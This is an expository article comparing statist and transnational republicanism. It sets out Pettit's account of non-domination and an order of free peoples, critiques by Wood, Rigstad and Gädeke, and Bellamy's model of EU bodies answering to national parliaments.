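# Statist and Transnational Republicanism on the Need for Global Institutions

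## Non-domination and the question of global institutions

Statist republicanism and transnational republicanism are two positions in political theory about what freedom requires beyond the borders of a single state. Both take their name from the Roman republic, along with the idea that a person is free when nobody else holds uncontrolled power over their choices. Republican theorists call subjection to such power domination, even if the holder never uses it, and its secure absence non-domination.

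Within one country, non-domination calls for familiar measures such as courts, elections, and laws on employment and marriage. What it requires across borders is less settled, because foreign armies, multinational companies and international lenders can also hold power over people who have no control over it. Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher who has done most to develop the theory, and the political theorist Richard Bellamy take the statist position that protection should come from states that answer to their own citizens and cooperate with one another. The philosopher James Bohman takes the transnational position that people need democratic powers in many overlapping communities, of which states are only one kind.

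### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out a standard republican example, in which the law allows a well-meaning master to treat his slaves as he pleases, but he happens to leave them alone. On the view that Isaiah Berlin made famous in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. On this view, the slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave can even become freer by learning to read his master's moods and keep out of trouble. Republicans think this is mistaken because, although the slave may be better off, he still acts only with his master's permission, which the master may withdraw at any time.

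A similar example involves a whole people. Suppose an empire rules a colony whose inhabitants have no political rights, but out of indifference hardly governs them. They revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley gave the republican answer in 1769 when he wrote that whoever could compel the American colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

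Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines a person as dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets the employee speak freely at election time. Pettit says the employee then has latitude but not liberty. Older texts call such power arbitrary, meaning that it is unchecked, not that it must be unjust or capricious. Pettit is concerned with domination in the basic liberties, such as speech, association and moving house, rather than in trifling choices. The basic liberties are choices that are important for a good life in a given society and that everyone can enjoy at once. By his test, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power.

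Interference can also occur without domination. A tax law interferes with everyone who has to pay, but it does not dominate citizens who share control over it. Yet non-interference seems to have some value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an imaginary community with rules for the tiniest details of life, all of them public and strictly applied, and notes that most people would not want to live there.

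Critics have suspected since the eighteenth century that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. Pettit answers that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that republicans prefer some to others. An exceptionally gentle master is unlikely to interfere, but he still has a master's power. This is a good answer wherever security depends on the temper of the powerful. Where laws and institutions provide security, the two ideals recommend much the same thing, so the choice between them matters less.

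The philosopher Niko Kolodny has raised a different objection. If the possibility of interference is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, since any group of people might band together against anyone. Pettit replies that an existing agent who can interfere with someone has power over them now, while the possibility that such an agent will one day appear is a risk to weigh by its probability and is not yet domination. He adds that an agent must know of its power in order to have it. Any charge of domination therefore has to identify an agent who can already interfere.

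### Alien control

Pettit uses the term "alien control" for control over a person's choices that the person does not check. It takes three forms: interference, invigilation and intimidation. Here A is the controller, B is the person controlled, and x is one of B's options.

One agent interferes with another by removing an option, replacing it with a worse version by attaching a penalty, or misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. States do all of this to one another. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) gives the example of economic sanctions, which replace the option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and paying the economic cost.

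Pettit uses "invigilate", which means to supervise an examination, to describe a controller, A, who stands by and interferes only if B is about to make a choice A dislikes. Even when B chooses what A likes and A does nothing, B's options have changed. Where B had x, B now has "x-provided-A-allows-it", and the same is true of every other option that A could block. Berlin had compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion, and who is therefore ultimately in charge even when B walks through whichever door B likes.

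Intimidation works through B's beliefs. B thinks that A is watching and could step in, and so avoids x, flatters A, or asks first. The effect on B is the same even if A is bluffing; Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". B must be aware of intimidation to suffer it, but can live under invigilation for years without knowing.

A state can control another through invigilation or intimidation without interfering, so an absence of interference is weak evidence that there is no domination. A small country that has never opposed its large neighbour may agree with it, or may have learnt the consequences of disagreeing. To tell which, one must know what the neighbour could do, and that is usually harder to establish than what it has done.

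Some kinds of influence are not alien control. An offer that B can refuse leaves option X in place and adds another, which Pettit writes as X-plus: doing X and accepting the reward. A penalty removes plain X, and an offer that B cannot refuse works like a penalty, however welcome it may be. This distinction is hard to apply when a government on the edge of default receives an offer of a loan with conditions. The government can refuse in the sense that no one will stop it, but a lender who can count on its desperation can dictate terms. Pettit has a similar worry about individuals whose need lets others extract contracts that leave them open to domination.

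Interference that B can call off does not dominate B either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her tonight, he interferes with her, but on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement tomorrow. A state that accepts a treaty limit on its own conduct, and can withdraw after a period of notice, is in roughly Andrea's position. The comparison weakens as leaving becomes more damaging. If withdrawal would ruin the country, the notice clause gives it little control.

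### Private and public domination

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties, *dominium*, and domination by the state, *imperium*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Examples of private domination include a husband's power over a wife without legal rights and an employer's power over workers who have nowhere else to go. The usual remedy is law, which needs a public authority strong enough to enforce it against the powerful. But such an authority can also dominate the people it protects. Pettit calls this the problem of "guarding against that guardian", and says that republicans have worried about it more often than about private power.

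A guardian that behaves well can still dominate the people it protects. Pettit imagines a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects from one another so well that they can look each other in the eye. They have escaped private domination, but they still live under public domination because they cannot control the government, which treats them well because it wishes to and could stop.

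Kolodny argues that a people able to control the state could also use it against any individual, and would therefore dominate everyone. Pettit answers that a people acting through elections, courts and protest has only a few ready-made plans for acting together, none of which targets an individual. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but this gives them no joint power to attack cyclists. Pettit's answer may not succeed within a state, since a hostile majority at the polls can look much like a plan to target someone. It also offers little reassurance about international agencies, because an agency with a permanent staff, a budget and discretion can make new plans as circumstances change. Pettit accordingly lists the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, all of which states set up by treaty, among the bodies that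 could dominate a people from outside, alongside stronger states and multinational corporations.

### What "global institution" can mean

Much of the disagreement about global institutions is hard to follow unless one knows which of four things a writer has in mind.

A forum is a place where governments, and sometimes others, try to persuade one another. The United Nations General Assembly is mostly a forum, since on most subjects its resolutions are only recommendations. Because a forum cannot compel anyone, it can embarrass a powerful state but not stop it, and it poses little threat to anyone's freedom.

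Treaty bodies with delegated powers can do more. The International Monetary Fund can refuse a loan, the World Trade Organization can authorise one member to retaliate against another, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state. Governments grant these powers but do not share control of them equally. For example, only five countries hold permanent seats on the Security Council.

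Some international courts are also open to individuals. At the European Court of Human Rights, a person who has first tried the domestic courts can bring a complaint against a member state without any government's permission. Most international justice does not work this way. At the International Court of Justice, for example, only states can be parties to a case, so an injured person depends on a government's willingness to sue.

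A world state would hold a monopoly of legitimate force over the whole planet, as each state now claims to do in its own territory. Pettit thinks such a state is very unlikely, because a state that gave up its power alone would hand its territory to another, and he does not expect all states to give up their power together. He allows that the republican ideal might be better satisfied under a world state, or with no states at all, but sets the question aside.

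### The dispute

Both sides in this debate want states to engage with one another and accept forums and treaties, but neither defends a world state. Pettit wants free peoples in an order of states, and Bellamy wants international bodies under the control of national parliaments. Bohman wants overlapping peoples whose members have the power to start deliberation themselves. The two sides differ over whether people should rely on their own state for protection against power from abroad, or whether people also need standing of their own in communities and institutions that cross borders.

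Statists worry that citizens have some real control over their own state but very little over anything larger, so a new international authority may become a new master. Transnational republicans worry about people whose state cannot or will not help them. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore give examples in *Domination and Global Political Justice*: undocumented immigrants who live under threat of deportation, workers for a global corporation rich enough to disobey national labour law, and a community on which a foreign charity imposes an unsuitable aid programme without having to answer for it. The two sides also disagree about freedom itself. For Pettit, freedom mainly requires that nobody can interfere at will. Bohman, whom Buckinx and colleagues quote, defines non-domination as the power to "influence the terms of cooperation with others and not be ruled by them". On that definition, a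 person with no say over the terms lacks freedom even if someone else protects them well.

### Five questions

Which view does better depends partly on who holds power over whom, and this varies from case to case. Five questions help identify the facts that matter to both sides.

1. Who could interfere in whose choices, and at what cost to themselves? Domination is a matter of degree, and it is at its worst when the powerful party can interfere for nothing and meet no opposition.

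2. Could the affected people's own state stop it, alone or with others? A government that can do nothing by itself against a large company or a stronger neighbour may manage a good deal in an alliance.

3. Was that state answerable to them? A capable government that its citizens do not control may protect them or may sell them out. Pettit holds that only states which represent their people have a valid claim against domination from outside. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, disagrees: to dominate any state, representative or not, is to dominate its people, at least in their basic power to decide how they will constitute themselves. If she is right, a bad government at home does not license control from abroad.

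4. Could affected persons bring the matter before a body obliged to decide, without their government's leave? A right to write letters or attend a consultation does not meet this condition, because the recipient may ignore what it hears.

5. What checked the body that did the checking? An agency, court or alliance strong enough to restrain one master has power of its own, and the people under it need some means of calling it off.

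## Pettit: free peoples in an order of states

Pettit set out his view of international order in two papers in 2010 and restated it in 2016. Each time he takes a world of separate states as given, so his conclusions depend on that assumption.

Within such a world, Pettit defends two ideals. The first is that everyone should belong to at least one free people, one whose own state does not dominate its members. The second is that free peoples should not be dominated by one another or by any other powerful body. As he puts it in his 2012 book, which Gädeke quotes, a state should be "an internationally undominated, domestically undominating defender" of its citizens' freedom.

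### Representative states

Pettit defines a people as the individuals over whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to speak. The state's citizens are the able-minded adults who live there more or less permanently, whether or not they share a religion, language or ancestry. The state may be rudimentary, such as a tribal authority. By this definition, a people and a state cannot exist without each other, and some of the later objections depend on this point.

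A state is also an agent, because it has goals and acts on judgments about how to reach them. It announces its attitudes by passing laws, signing treaties and declaring policies, whereas observers can only guess at the attitudes of an animal or a simple robot. Others can complain when a state breaks its word. A parliament, a court and a central bank may all make commitments for the same state, so it needs a procedure for settling conflicts between them.

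Whether these words and actions also belong to the people depends on who controls the state. Pettit calls a state "representative" if it is effective and its citizens have the means to control what it says and does in their name. Majority rule alone does not give them that control, since a religious or ethnic minority that lost every vote would live under the majority's will. Citizens want different things, so a state cannot do what each of them wants, but Pettit argues that they can share control over the terms on which it acts. Over many years of argument, people come to rely on common standards, such as equality, free speech and the rule of law. They still disagree about policy, but they can force officials to drop policies that breach those standards and to choose among the rest by procedures that also respect those standards.

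He uses the tough-luck test to judge whether this control is good enough. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near your home or raises the tax on your line of business. If you share in setting the terms of the system that made the decision, you can treat the setback as bad luck, like storm damage. If you have reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it, the state dominates you. For relations between private persons he keeps the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look others in the eye. The subjects of a benevolent colonial government might pass the eyeball test among themselves, but their government would fail the tough-luck test.

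Pettit concedes that even the best existing states fall short of full popular control, so he needs a lower threshold for counting a state as representative. Gädeke finds his threshold surprisingly lenient. Democracies qualify because they respond to their citizens, but Pettit also allows that an effective, non-oppressive state without democratic procedures may represent its people in an "indicative" sense, meaning roughly that its conduct is a fair sign of what they would want. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the colonial government. The lenient threshold may be sensible for deciding which governments should have full standing abroad, but meeting it does not show that a state's citizens are free.

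### How outside power reaches citizens

It is not obvious why republicans should care about the freedom of states. A state is not a person, and Pettit says he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such. His argument goes through the citizens:

1. The citizens of a representative state escape domination by it because they control what it does.
2. If an outside body can block or penalise some of the state's choices at will, what the state does in those matters depends partly on that body.
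3. To that extent, the citizens no longer control their state.
4. The state then carries the outsider's power into their lives through its own laws and policies.

Suppose a parliament wants to raise the tax on corporate profits, and the country's largest employer says it would leave. The parliament drops the bill and cuts school spending instead. Voters can still remove their representatives, but the replacements will face the same threat. The argument does not apply to constraints that a state endorses, as it may when it joins a treaty. Pettit concludes that his two ideals are aspects of one, because a people with excellent institutions at home is not free if an outsider can dictate what those institutions do.

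Pettit identifies three outside sources of domination. The most familiar is other states, which can invade, impose sanctions, or make it hard for a country to join important forums and agreements. The second is private bodies. A transnational church can threaten to excommunicate believers unless their government gives way, a terrorist network can threaten violence, and a company can threaten to relocate unless the government relaxes its environmental or workplace rules. The third is international agencies, which can withhold recognition or assistance. In most of these examples, the threat alone is enough for what Pettit calls alien control.

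The company is the hardest of these cases, because a business that moves its factory seems to be acting just like a customer who changes shops, and a country has no general right to anyone's investment. Pettit includes it because the threat to move attaches a penalty, unemployment, to a law that the people could otherwise have passed. This is persuasive when one employer supports a whole region and can dictate its terms, but much less so when a thousand small firms each respond to a tax rise, since none of them can make the government do anything.

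### Sovereign liberties and straight talk

Within a country, the basic liberties include only choices that everyone can enjoy at once, and Pettit applies the same reasoning to peoples. Their sovereign liberties are the choices that each people should be able to make without outside domination while every other people can do the same.

Sovereign liberties are much narrower than the sovereignty that princes claimed after the Westphalian treaties of 1648, when they could do more or less as they wished within their own borders. They do not include interfering with other peoples by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. Nor do they include one-sidedly using up shared fish stocks, contributing to climate change or encouraging the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They also do not include a government's oppression of its own people.

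Pettit expects a complete list of sovereign liberties to emerge from long debate and compromise between states, and he calls working out its proper range a major task for political theory. This leaves some of the most serious disputes open. A poor country that wants to burn coal, as rich countries did when they industrialised, may deny that its emissions are one-sided. The country and its critics can both accept Pettit's principle and still disagree about whether outside pressure violates a sovereign liberty.

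Even when the list of liberties is settled, peoples need enough protection, and sometimes resources, to use them. Pettit proposes a straight-talk test for whether they have enough. Peoples pass if their representatives can be frank and straightforward with one another. The representatives may bargain hard, but none should have to adopt what he calls "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and none may speak as a master.

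He admits that this test is less vivid than the eyeball test. It is also harder to apply, because diplomats choose their words carefully even among equals, and a dependent government can sound defiant to please voters at home. It is better to look at what would happen to a government that spoke frankly. If a country could lose a loan it needs because its finance minister criticised the lender's foreign policy, it fails the test, however boldly she talks about other things.

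### Who could restrain a strong state?

A people needs other bodies to respect its sovereign liberties, and strong states are the hardest to hold to this. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit considers several remedies and rejects the two that seem simplest, including a benevolent hegemon, a single state powerful enough to keep the rest in order. Such a state might prevent many invasions, but every other people would depend on its continued goodwill, as the slave of a kindly master does. Pettit similarly worries that a single donor that feeds a starving country may come to dominate it, so he wants states to give such aid together, led by international organisations.

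The other simple remedy is a world state, which Pettit sets aside as infeasible. This is a weaker objection than saying it would be undesirable, so a critic can agree with him about the obstacles and still treat a world state as the goal.

That leaves the agencies that states create by treaty, which may dominate their weak members or fail to restrain their strong ones. Pettit discusses the first danger in *Legitimate International Institutions*, a 2010 chapter, where he observes that international agencies can dominate states just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate in relation to its citizens, and he asks what could do the same for an agency in relation to its member states.

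Pettit's solution follows the domestic model, with member states in place of citizens. He holds that an agency should identify standards that all its members can recognise, and should keep both its aims and its decision procedures within them. The tough-luck test applies fairly naturally to states. A government that loses a trade dispute under rules it accepted, before judges it helped to choose, can regard the loss as tough luck. But if the agency made up a rule for the occasion, or applied one that it waives for richer members, the government has good reason to complain of domination.

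Pettit thinks that states can hold agencies accountable to such standards. States write the founding treaty, choose the leadership and provide the money, and they can usually withdraw. Agencies also lack armies and tax collectors of their own. For the same reasons, he doubts that agencies can restrain a strong state, since they depend on strong states for much of what they do.

But an agency can be accountable to its members collectively without being accountable to each of them. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on a country's financial quota, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the total. The United States has about a sixth of the votes and can therefore block these decisions alone, which no small borrower can do. At the World Trade Organization, the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had refused to agree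 to new appointments. In both organisations a strong member has real control, but that does not protect a weak one. An agency that cannot restrain the United States may still be able to impose conditions on Zambia. International economic law is therefore a demanding test of Pettit's assumptions, and most of the examples that Thomas (2015) uses to test them in *"Globalising sovereignty"?* come from this field.

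### Common reasons, esteem and coalitions

Even if agencies cannot compel strong states, Pettit thinks they can still change how those states behave, because they give states a forum for argument. A delegate who wants other countries' support has to give reasons they might accept, not just say that a proposal suits her own government. Over time, states come to recognise certain considerations as relevant, even when they disagree about how much weight to give them. Pettit calls these common global reasons, and in his later paper global public reasons. They play the same role among states that shared standards of equality or free speech play among the citizens of one country.

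Common reasons limit what a government can openly defend. A government may win support for an invasion to protect civilians, but it would win very little if it admitted it was invading for the oil. Pettit accepts that talk of equal peoples may be hypocritical, only "the tribute that vice pays to virtue", but he still thinks it is useful. Most states claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples, so others can hold them to that claim. A state that ignores it will lose esteem and, with it, some of its soft power, the power to get its way by attraction rather than force or payment.

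How much this helps depends on how badly a state needs the good opinion of others. A middle-sized country looking for trade partners has a lot to lose. A very powerful one may decide to accept the disapproval, as the United States did when it rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua. Strong states also send more lawyers and negotiators to most forums, and they may get considerations that favour them accepted as common reasons. Loss of esteem does make interference less attractive, which on Pettit's account reduces domination, but the powerful state still decides whether to interfere despite that loss.

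Pettit's other remedy, coalitions of weaker states, can make the cost much higher. He says weaker states may have to combine against stronger ones instead of relying on fully international bodies, over which the strong may have undue influence. He suggests that countries rich in natural resources might likewise agree on environmental rules for the mining companies they usually compete to attract.

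Suppose ten small countries each supply a tenth of the copper that a large country imports. If the large country bullies one of them, it risks losing at most a tenth of those imports, and the other nine will probably be glad to sell it more. If the ten form a coalition and agree to stop selling whenever it threatens any of them, it risks losing all its imported copper by bullying even the smallest. The coalition protects its members without weakening the large country or requiring them to submit to a new authority.

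However, the agreement gives each member a reason to break it. Once nine countries have stopped selling, the tenth can demand a high price. A large country that understands this will offer one member a private deal before it threatens another, and may not have to carry out the threat. The coalition protects its members only if they expect one another to keep the agreement, which is most likely when they share other interests and can quickly see who is cheating. Coalitions also have to be watched, because ten copper producers that can resist a great power can also dictate terms to a small country that needs wiring for its hospitals.

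### Goals and limits for international bodies

A political ideal is only a "wish-list", Pettit says, unless somebody is in a position to act on it. The main agents he has in mind are states and organised groups of states, along with the agencies they set up. International non-governmental organisations and individuals can press them to act. He gives states and their organisations six goals. The first three would be needed in any world of equally free peoples:

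- to agree on the sovereign liberties, decide which global goods justify limiting them, and support both with an effective system of international law;
- to guard against criminal and terrorist networks, and against multinational companies that exploit the competition for investment to lower taxes and standards;
- to act together on common problems such as public health, sustainable development, trade on non-dominating terms, and free-riding by individual states.

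The other three are remedies for the failures of the actual world:

- to help people whose state cannot provide for their basic welfare, in a way that gets the state working again instead of keeping it dependent;
- to protect people from oppression by their own state, when the collateral costs allow, and again with the aim of restoring the state;
- to provide for refugees who cannot lead a normal life at home.

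Pettit also limits how states and their organisations may pursue these goals. He says they must act jointly under common standards, and should intervene in a country only on grounds that states already widely recognise, such as established human rights. An attractive but disputed theory of rights is not enough. A government can therefore be bad enough to justify a revolution by its own citizens but not intervention from outside.

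States are the main actors in this scheme, and individuals appear mainly as beneficiaries. James Bohman objects that this sets too weak a standard, since people can be protected without having the power to initiate changes to the terms they live under. Other critics think Pettit asks too little of institutions or defines peoples and representative states wrongly.

### Would only a global state be enough?

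In *Republican International Relations*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2015) starts from Pettit's own idea of freedom and concludes that republicans must work towards a global state. He draws on Pettit's distinction, in the 1997 book *Republicanism*, between two ways to end domination. Under "reciprocal power", the parties become equal enough to defend themselves. Under "constitutional provision", an authority above them protects each from the others.

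Wood argues that reciprocal power between countries would not work. He considers an old proposal by the Scottish republican Andrew Fletcher to give countries fixed forts, which can defend territory but cannot conquer it. But modern armies would still need mobile weapons, and a government that felt safe behind its forts might be more willing to send troops abroad. Much of the technology for defending computer networks can also be used to attack them. Forts also offer no protection against an embargo. Making countries economically equal would mean breaking up the large ones against the wishes of many of their people, which would itself be a form of domination.

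Wood then considers a league of nations like the one Immanuel Kant proposed, which states may join and leave freely and in which no member may coerce another. He argues that domination would persist even if every country joined and sincerely followed republican principles, because nothing would force the strong to go on behaving well. Fear of losing esteem within the league would discourage interference, but a weak country would remain in much the same position as a slave whose master gives him great latitude. Wood thinks the only remaining option is a global state that gives all countries equal rights, keeps them out of gross poverty, lets them contest decisions, and has some kind of police to enforce the rules.

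This is a serious problem for any view that relies on esteem. It is less damaging to coalitions, because Wood gets his result partly by defining a league as a body whose members never coerce one another. Pettit's order has no such rule. He allows that states may retaliate for earlier offences, and he expects them to organise to police their rights. States that have promised to punish an attack on any one of them do not rely on the attacker's good nature, even though they are not yet a global state. If they can be trusted to act, they provide the assured penalty for interference that Wood asks for.

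Any of the allies may back out when the time comes, and Wood is right that this falls short of a guarantee. But a global state would not automatically provide one either. Its police would have to be strong enough to coerce the largest countries, so they could overpower any small country that objected to their conduct. That country would have no allies outside the state and nowhere to withdraw to. Courts and elections might keep such a government in check, but they would have to do so over a population of billions with very different interests. Both arrangements leave people exposed, since an alliance may fail to protect them and a global state may come to dominate them. A republican who treats protection as a matter of degree, as Pettit does, can reasonably prefer the alliance as long as nobody knows how to control a global state.

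### Are peoples so separate?

Mark Rigstad argues that Pettit promises more equality than liberal theorists do but fails to deliver it between countries. He compares Pettit's theory with the law of peoples proposed by the American liberal philosopher John Rawls, which also treats peoples as the basic units of international justice. Rigstad thinks that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can secure freedom at home by its own efforts. He also thinks that Pettit defines domination too narrowly, as something that identifiable agents impose deliberately or through negligence. That would leave out harm from the structure of the world economy. For example, a seamstress may have almost no bargaining power because of tariffs, debts and buying practices in a dozen countries, even though nobody in those countries had her in mind.

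The charge about self-sufficiency is the easiest to answer. Pettit says outright that a people can be free only within an international order that protects its sovereign liberties, and that international regulation may be essential for democracy at home. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defend a closely related position they call republican internationalism. Pettit describes their view as broadly congenial, and cites them in support of his own claims that treaty bodies can dominate peoples and that freedom from outside domination is part of what it means to be a free people. Internationalists of this kind still aim for self-governing states, but they want institutions between states because they do not expect a state to remain self-governing by itself.

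Pettit holds that only agents dominate, but that structures can make it easier for them to do so, and that the way to deal with the agents is often to change the structures first. In the seamstress's case, he would look at her employer. If trade rules and debts leave her with one possible employer, who can therefore treat her as he likes, republicans have a reason to change the rules. But Pettit cannot call her hardship domination if no one has power over her. Rigstad would count this as a gap in the theory. The theory may be better for it, though, since poverty is bad enough to justify action without being described as a loss of freedom, and the two can require different remedies.

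The point about separateness is harder to answer. Pettit defines citizens generously, as anyone who lives in a country more or less permanently, so an undocumented immigrant who has been there for twenty years has a claim to share in controlling the state. But many people are subject to states in which they do not live. A farmer downstream of a foreign dam has no share in controlling the state that built it. He has to hope that his own government will take up his case and has enough influence to win it. If it does not, this can count as a failure under Pettit's theory, but the farmer's only remedies are to press his government or find a sympathetic organisation.

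### States that do not represent their people

Gädeke's objection concerns the people least able to rely on their own government. Pettit says both that every people has a claim against outside domination and that only representative states have one. Gädeke distinguishes two ways to make sense of this.

One explanation is that a people exists as a group only if it has institutions through which to control its state. Without them there are only separate individuals, so an outsider that dominates their state is not dominating a people. This would explain the difference, but it conflicts with Pettit's statement that every people has a claim, however its state is organised, and with his later definition, on which there is a people wherever there is a state.

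The other explanation is that protecting a murderous government from outside control could help it to go on murdering. Pettit says that to treat the non-domination of such a state as an ideal "would be madness", and that people may even applaud some exercises of dominating control over illegitimate states. On this reading, dominating the state is still bad in itself, but protecting its citizens may matter more.

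Gädeke replies that this treats domination as a single act whose harms and benefits one can add up, when it is a continuing relationship. Suppose a foreign power overthrows a dictator and frees his prisoners. The prisoners are better off, but if the foreign power can still remove any later government it dislikes, the people cannot decide how to govern themselves. The foreign power now dominates them in the dictator's place, even if it has so far treated them better. Gädeke therefore wants the international order to recognise every state as a member. She does not think this means ignoring what governments do to their own citizens, because domination at home concerns republicans just as much.

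In Pettit's defence, full membership brings benefits that an oppressive government can use against its people. Such a government may be able to borrow in their name, sell their minerals, and vote on rules that bind others. His limits on intervention also rule out much of what worries Gädeke, because he requires states to act together, on grounds that are already widely accepted, and with the aim of getting the local state working again. A great power that stayed on to choose the next government would violate all three requirements.

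Even so, Gädeke has the stronger argument about control from abroad. Pettit's limits govern how outsiders should behave, but republicans do not usually think good behaviour is enough when someone holds unchecked power. If a people under a dictator has no standing against its would-be rescuers, it depends on their restraint. Pettit has a better case about the privileges of membership, since refusing to let a dictator sign contracts in his people's name does not subject them to anyone new. States could therefore deny such a government the right to speak for its people without claiming any right to control it.

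## Bellamy: international bodies under the control of national parliaments

Pettit relies on member states to control international agencies, but he says less about how citizens can follow and control what their governments do there. A finance minister, for example, may have an equal vote on the board of an international fund and use it in ways that voters at home never hear about. Richard Bellamy tries to fill this gap in *A Republican Europe of States* (2019). He proposes that international bodies should answer to national governments, which should in turn answer to their own parliaments and voters for what they do in those bodies. He is also more sceptical than Pettit of larger democracies, because he thinks that moving democracy above the state would be undesirable even if it were possible.

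Bellamy works out his proposal for the European Union, where the Commission drafts laws. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, usually adopts them together with the directly elected European Parliament, and the Court of Justice interprets them.

### Why democracy needs a people

Bellamy's starting point is that reasonable people disagree about taxes, schools and punishment because they have led different lives and care about different things. Experts cannot settle these questions for them, but they still need common decisions. Majority rule counts everyone's view equally, without anyone deciding in advance which view is right. Those who lose a vote can therefore accept that they ought to obey the new law, even if they think it unjust and campaign to repeal it.

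Bellamy thinks that majority rule treats people as equals only when they have a roughly equal stake in the whole range of decisions, so that those who lose on fishing may win on housing. Suppose that a fishing nation of five million joins a single electorate with eighty million people who eat fish but do not catch any. Its citizens have equal votes, but they lose every vote about quotas. For majority rule to treat people as equals, voters must also care enough about one another to look for policies that they can defend in public. Shared newspapers and broadcasters help, because a politician who addresses everyone at once cannot easily promise opposite things to different groups.

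Voters also need to be able to hold someone responsible. A party that hopes to govern a country has to offer a programme that covers taxes, pensions, defence and much else, and voters can punish it if the parts do not fit together. Bellamy thinks voters would lose this power under transnational schemes such as Bohman's, which spread authority over many bodies below, above and across states. A climate body might raise the price of fuel while a trade body exposed the local factory to cheaper imports. Each might have good reasons, but a family that lost its income and could not heat its house would not know whom to vote out.

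A single government above the states could consider such effects together. But Bellamy worries that common rules would leave too little room for the very different economies and welfare systems that European countries have built, often after long political struggles. In *A European republic of sovereign states*, Bellamy (2017) concludes that both alternatives would probably produce more domination than they removed.

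Bellamy says that sovereign states help to turn their inhabitants into a public, but if so, a larger government might create a larger public. India holds national elections despite having dozens of languages, so a common language cannot be essential. Bellamy replies that people are attached to their existing political cultures, that past mergers usually involved war and coercion, and that multinational states have generally had to give their minorities considerable self-government. These are strong reasons not to impose a larger democracy on people who do not want one, but they do not show that one could never grow by consent. In *A European Association of Democratic States*, Bellamy notes that turnout for the European Parliament rose from 42.61 per cent in 2014 to 50.66 per cent in 2019, possibly because of Brexit. If people take more interest in a European election when more seems to be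 at stake, the lack of a European public may partly result from Europe's current institutions.

### What states owe one another

Bellamy thinks that a self-governing people must take everyone else into account. He calls his position cosmopolitan statism. It is cosmopolitan because he holds that every individual counts equally, whatever their country, and statist because he thinks that self-governing states are the best setting in which to treat people as equals. Whether or not their voters approve, states must help to secure basic human rights, prevent environmental catastrophe, and assist societies too poor to govern themselves effectively. Reasonable people can still disagree about how to meet these duties and who should pay, so states need a legitimate way to decide.

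States also have to cooperate for the sake of their own democracies. If a country votes for a clean river and its upstream neighbour votes for a chemical plant, the first vote achieves very little. The same happens when one country taxes companies to pay for schools and another cuts its rate to attract them. Neighbours can do this without intending any harm. A people that wants others to respect its decisions therefore has reason to respect theirs, and to agree on rules where their decisions conflict. Bellamy argues that citizens are free from domination only if they have equal influence and control over political authority in their own state, and that state belongs to an association of democratic states whose elected representatives have equal influence and control over its rules. On this view, leaving the association does not restore control. Bellamy regards Brexit as a mistake because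 Britain would still live with the effects of its neighbours' decisions but would have no share in making them.

Bellamy's second condition covers only democracies. Pettit allows that some effective governments without democratic procedures may represent their people, whereas Bellamy doubts that even well-meaning rulers can do so without such procedures in a modern society with diverse values. This makes Bellamy's account of representation more convincing than Pettit's, but also less widely applicable. It explains how France and Denmark should make rules together, but gives much less guidance on how either should do so with China.

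### From voters to international bodies and back

Bellamy calls his model republican intergovernmentalism. Governments make the agreements, but they must treat one another as equals and stay under the control of their own citizens. He borrows the two-level game from the political scientist Robert Putnam. A minister bargains with foreign ministers abroad and with her parliament and voters at home, and she needs a deal that both sides will accept. Control should run from citizens through parliament and government to the negotiations, then to any body the governments create, and back to parliament.

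Citizens can use elections to control their parliament's international policy only if the parties offer them a choice about it. Bellamy thinks the main centre-left and centre-right parties have avoided giving voters this choice on Europe. They find it awkward to attack policies they helped make together in the European Parliament, and they fear that any argument about Europe will benefit parties hostile to the EU. The public debate is therefore mostly about whether the EU should exist. A voter who wants to stay in the EU but loosen its limits on public spending may find no major party campaigning for that.

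A parliament controls its government by questioning ministers and approving budgets, and in most of Europe it can also remove the government. Every national parliament in the EU has a committee that examines European proposals. Denmark's goes further than most, because ministers must bring it their negotiating position on important matters before they go to Brussels. The weak point is that members of parliament are not in the room, so they cannot easily check a minister's claim that she fought hard and lost, and those from the governing party may not want to. Bellamy is particularly critical of the Eurogroup, the informal monthly meetings of finance ministers from countries that use the euro, because it has great influence over national budgets and faces little parliamentary scrutiny.

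In the negotiations, control means that each government can help to set the terms and refuse bad ones. The voting rules in the Council give some protection, since most laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states containing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither the large countries nor the small ones can easily impose a law on the others. But voting rules do not help a government that is in no position to refuse. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that the country's creditors had offered for further loans. Eight days later their government, close to bankruptcy, agreed to a programme of further cuts and tax rises. The German parliament also voted on whether to lend, which gave German citizens real control over their own money but made it harder for Greek citizens to control theirs. Bellamy wants governments to be accountable to their own citizens and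 equal in their dealings with each other, but a strong parliament in a rich country can make negotiations less equal.

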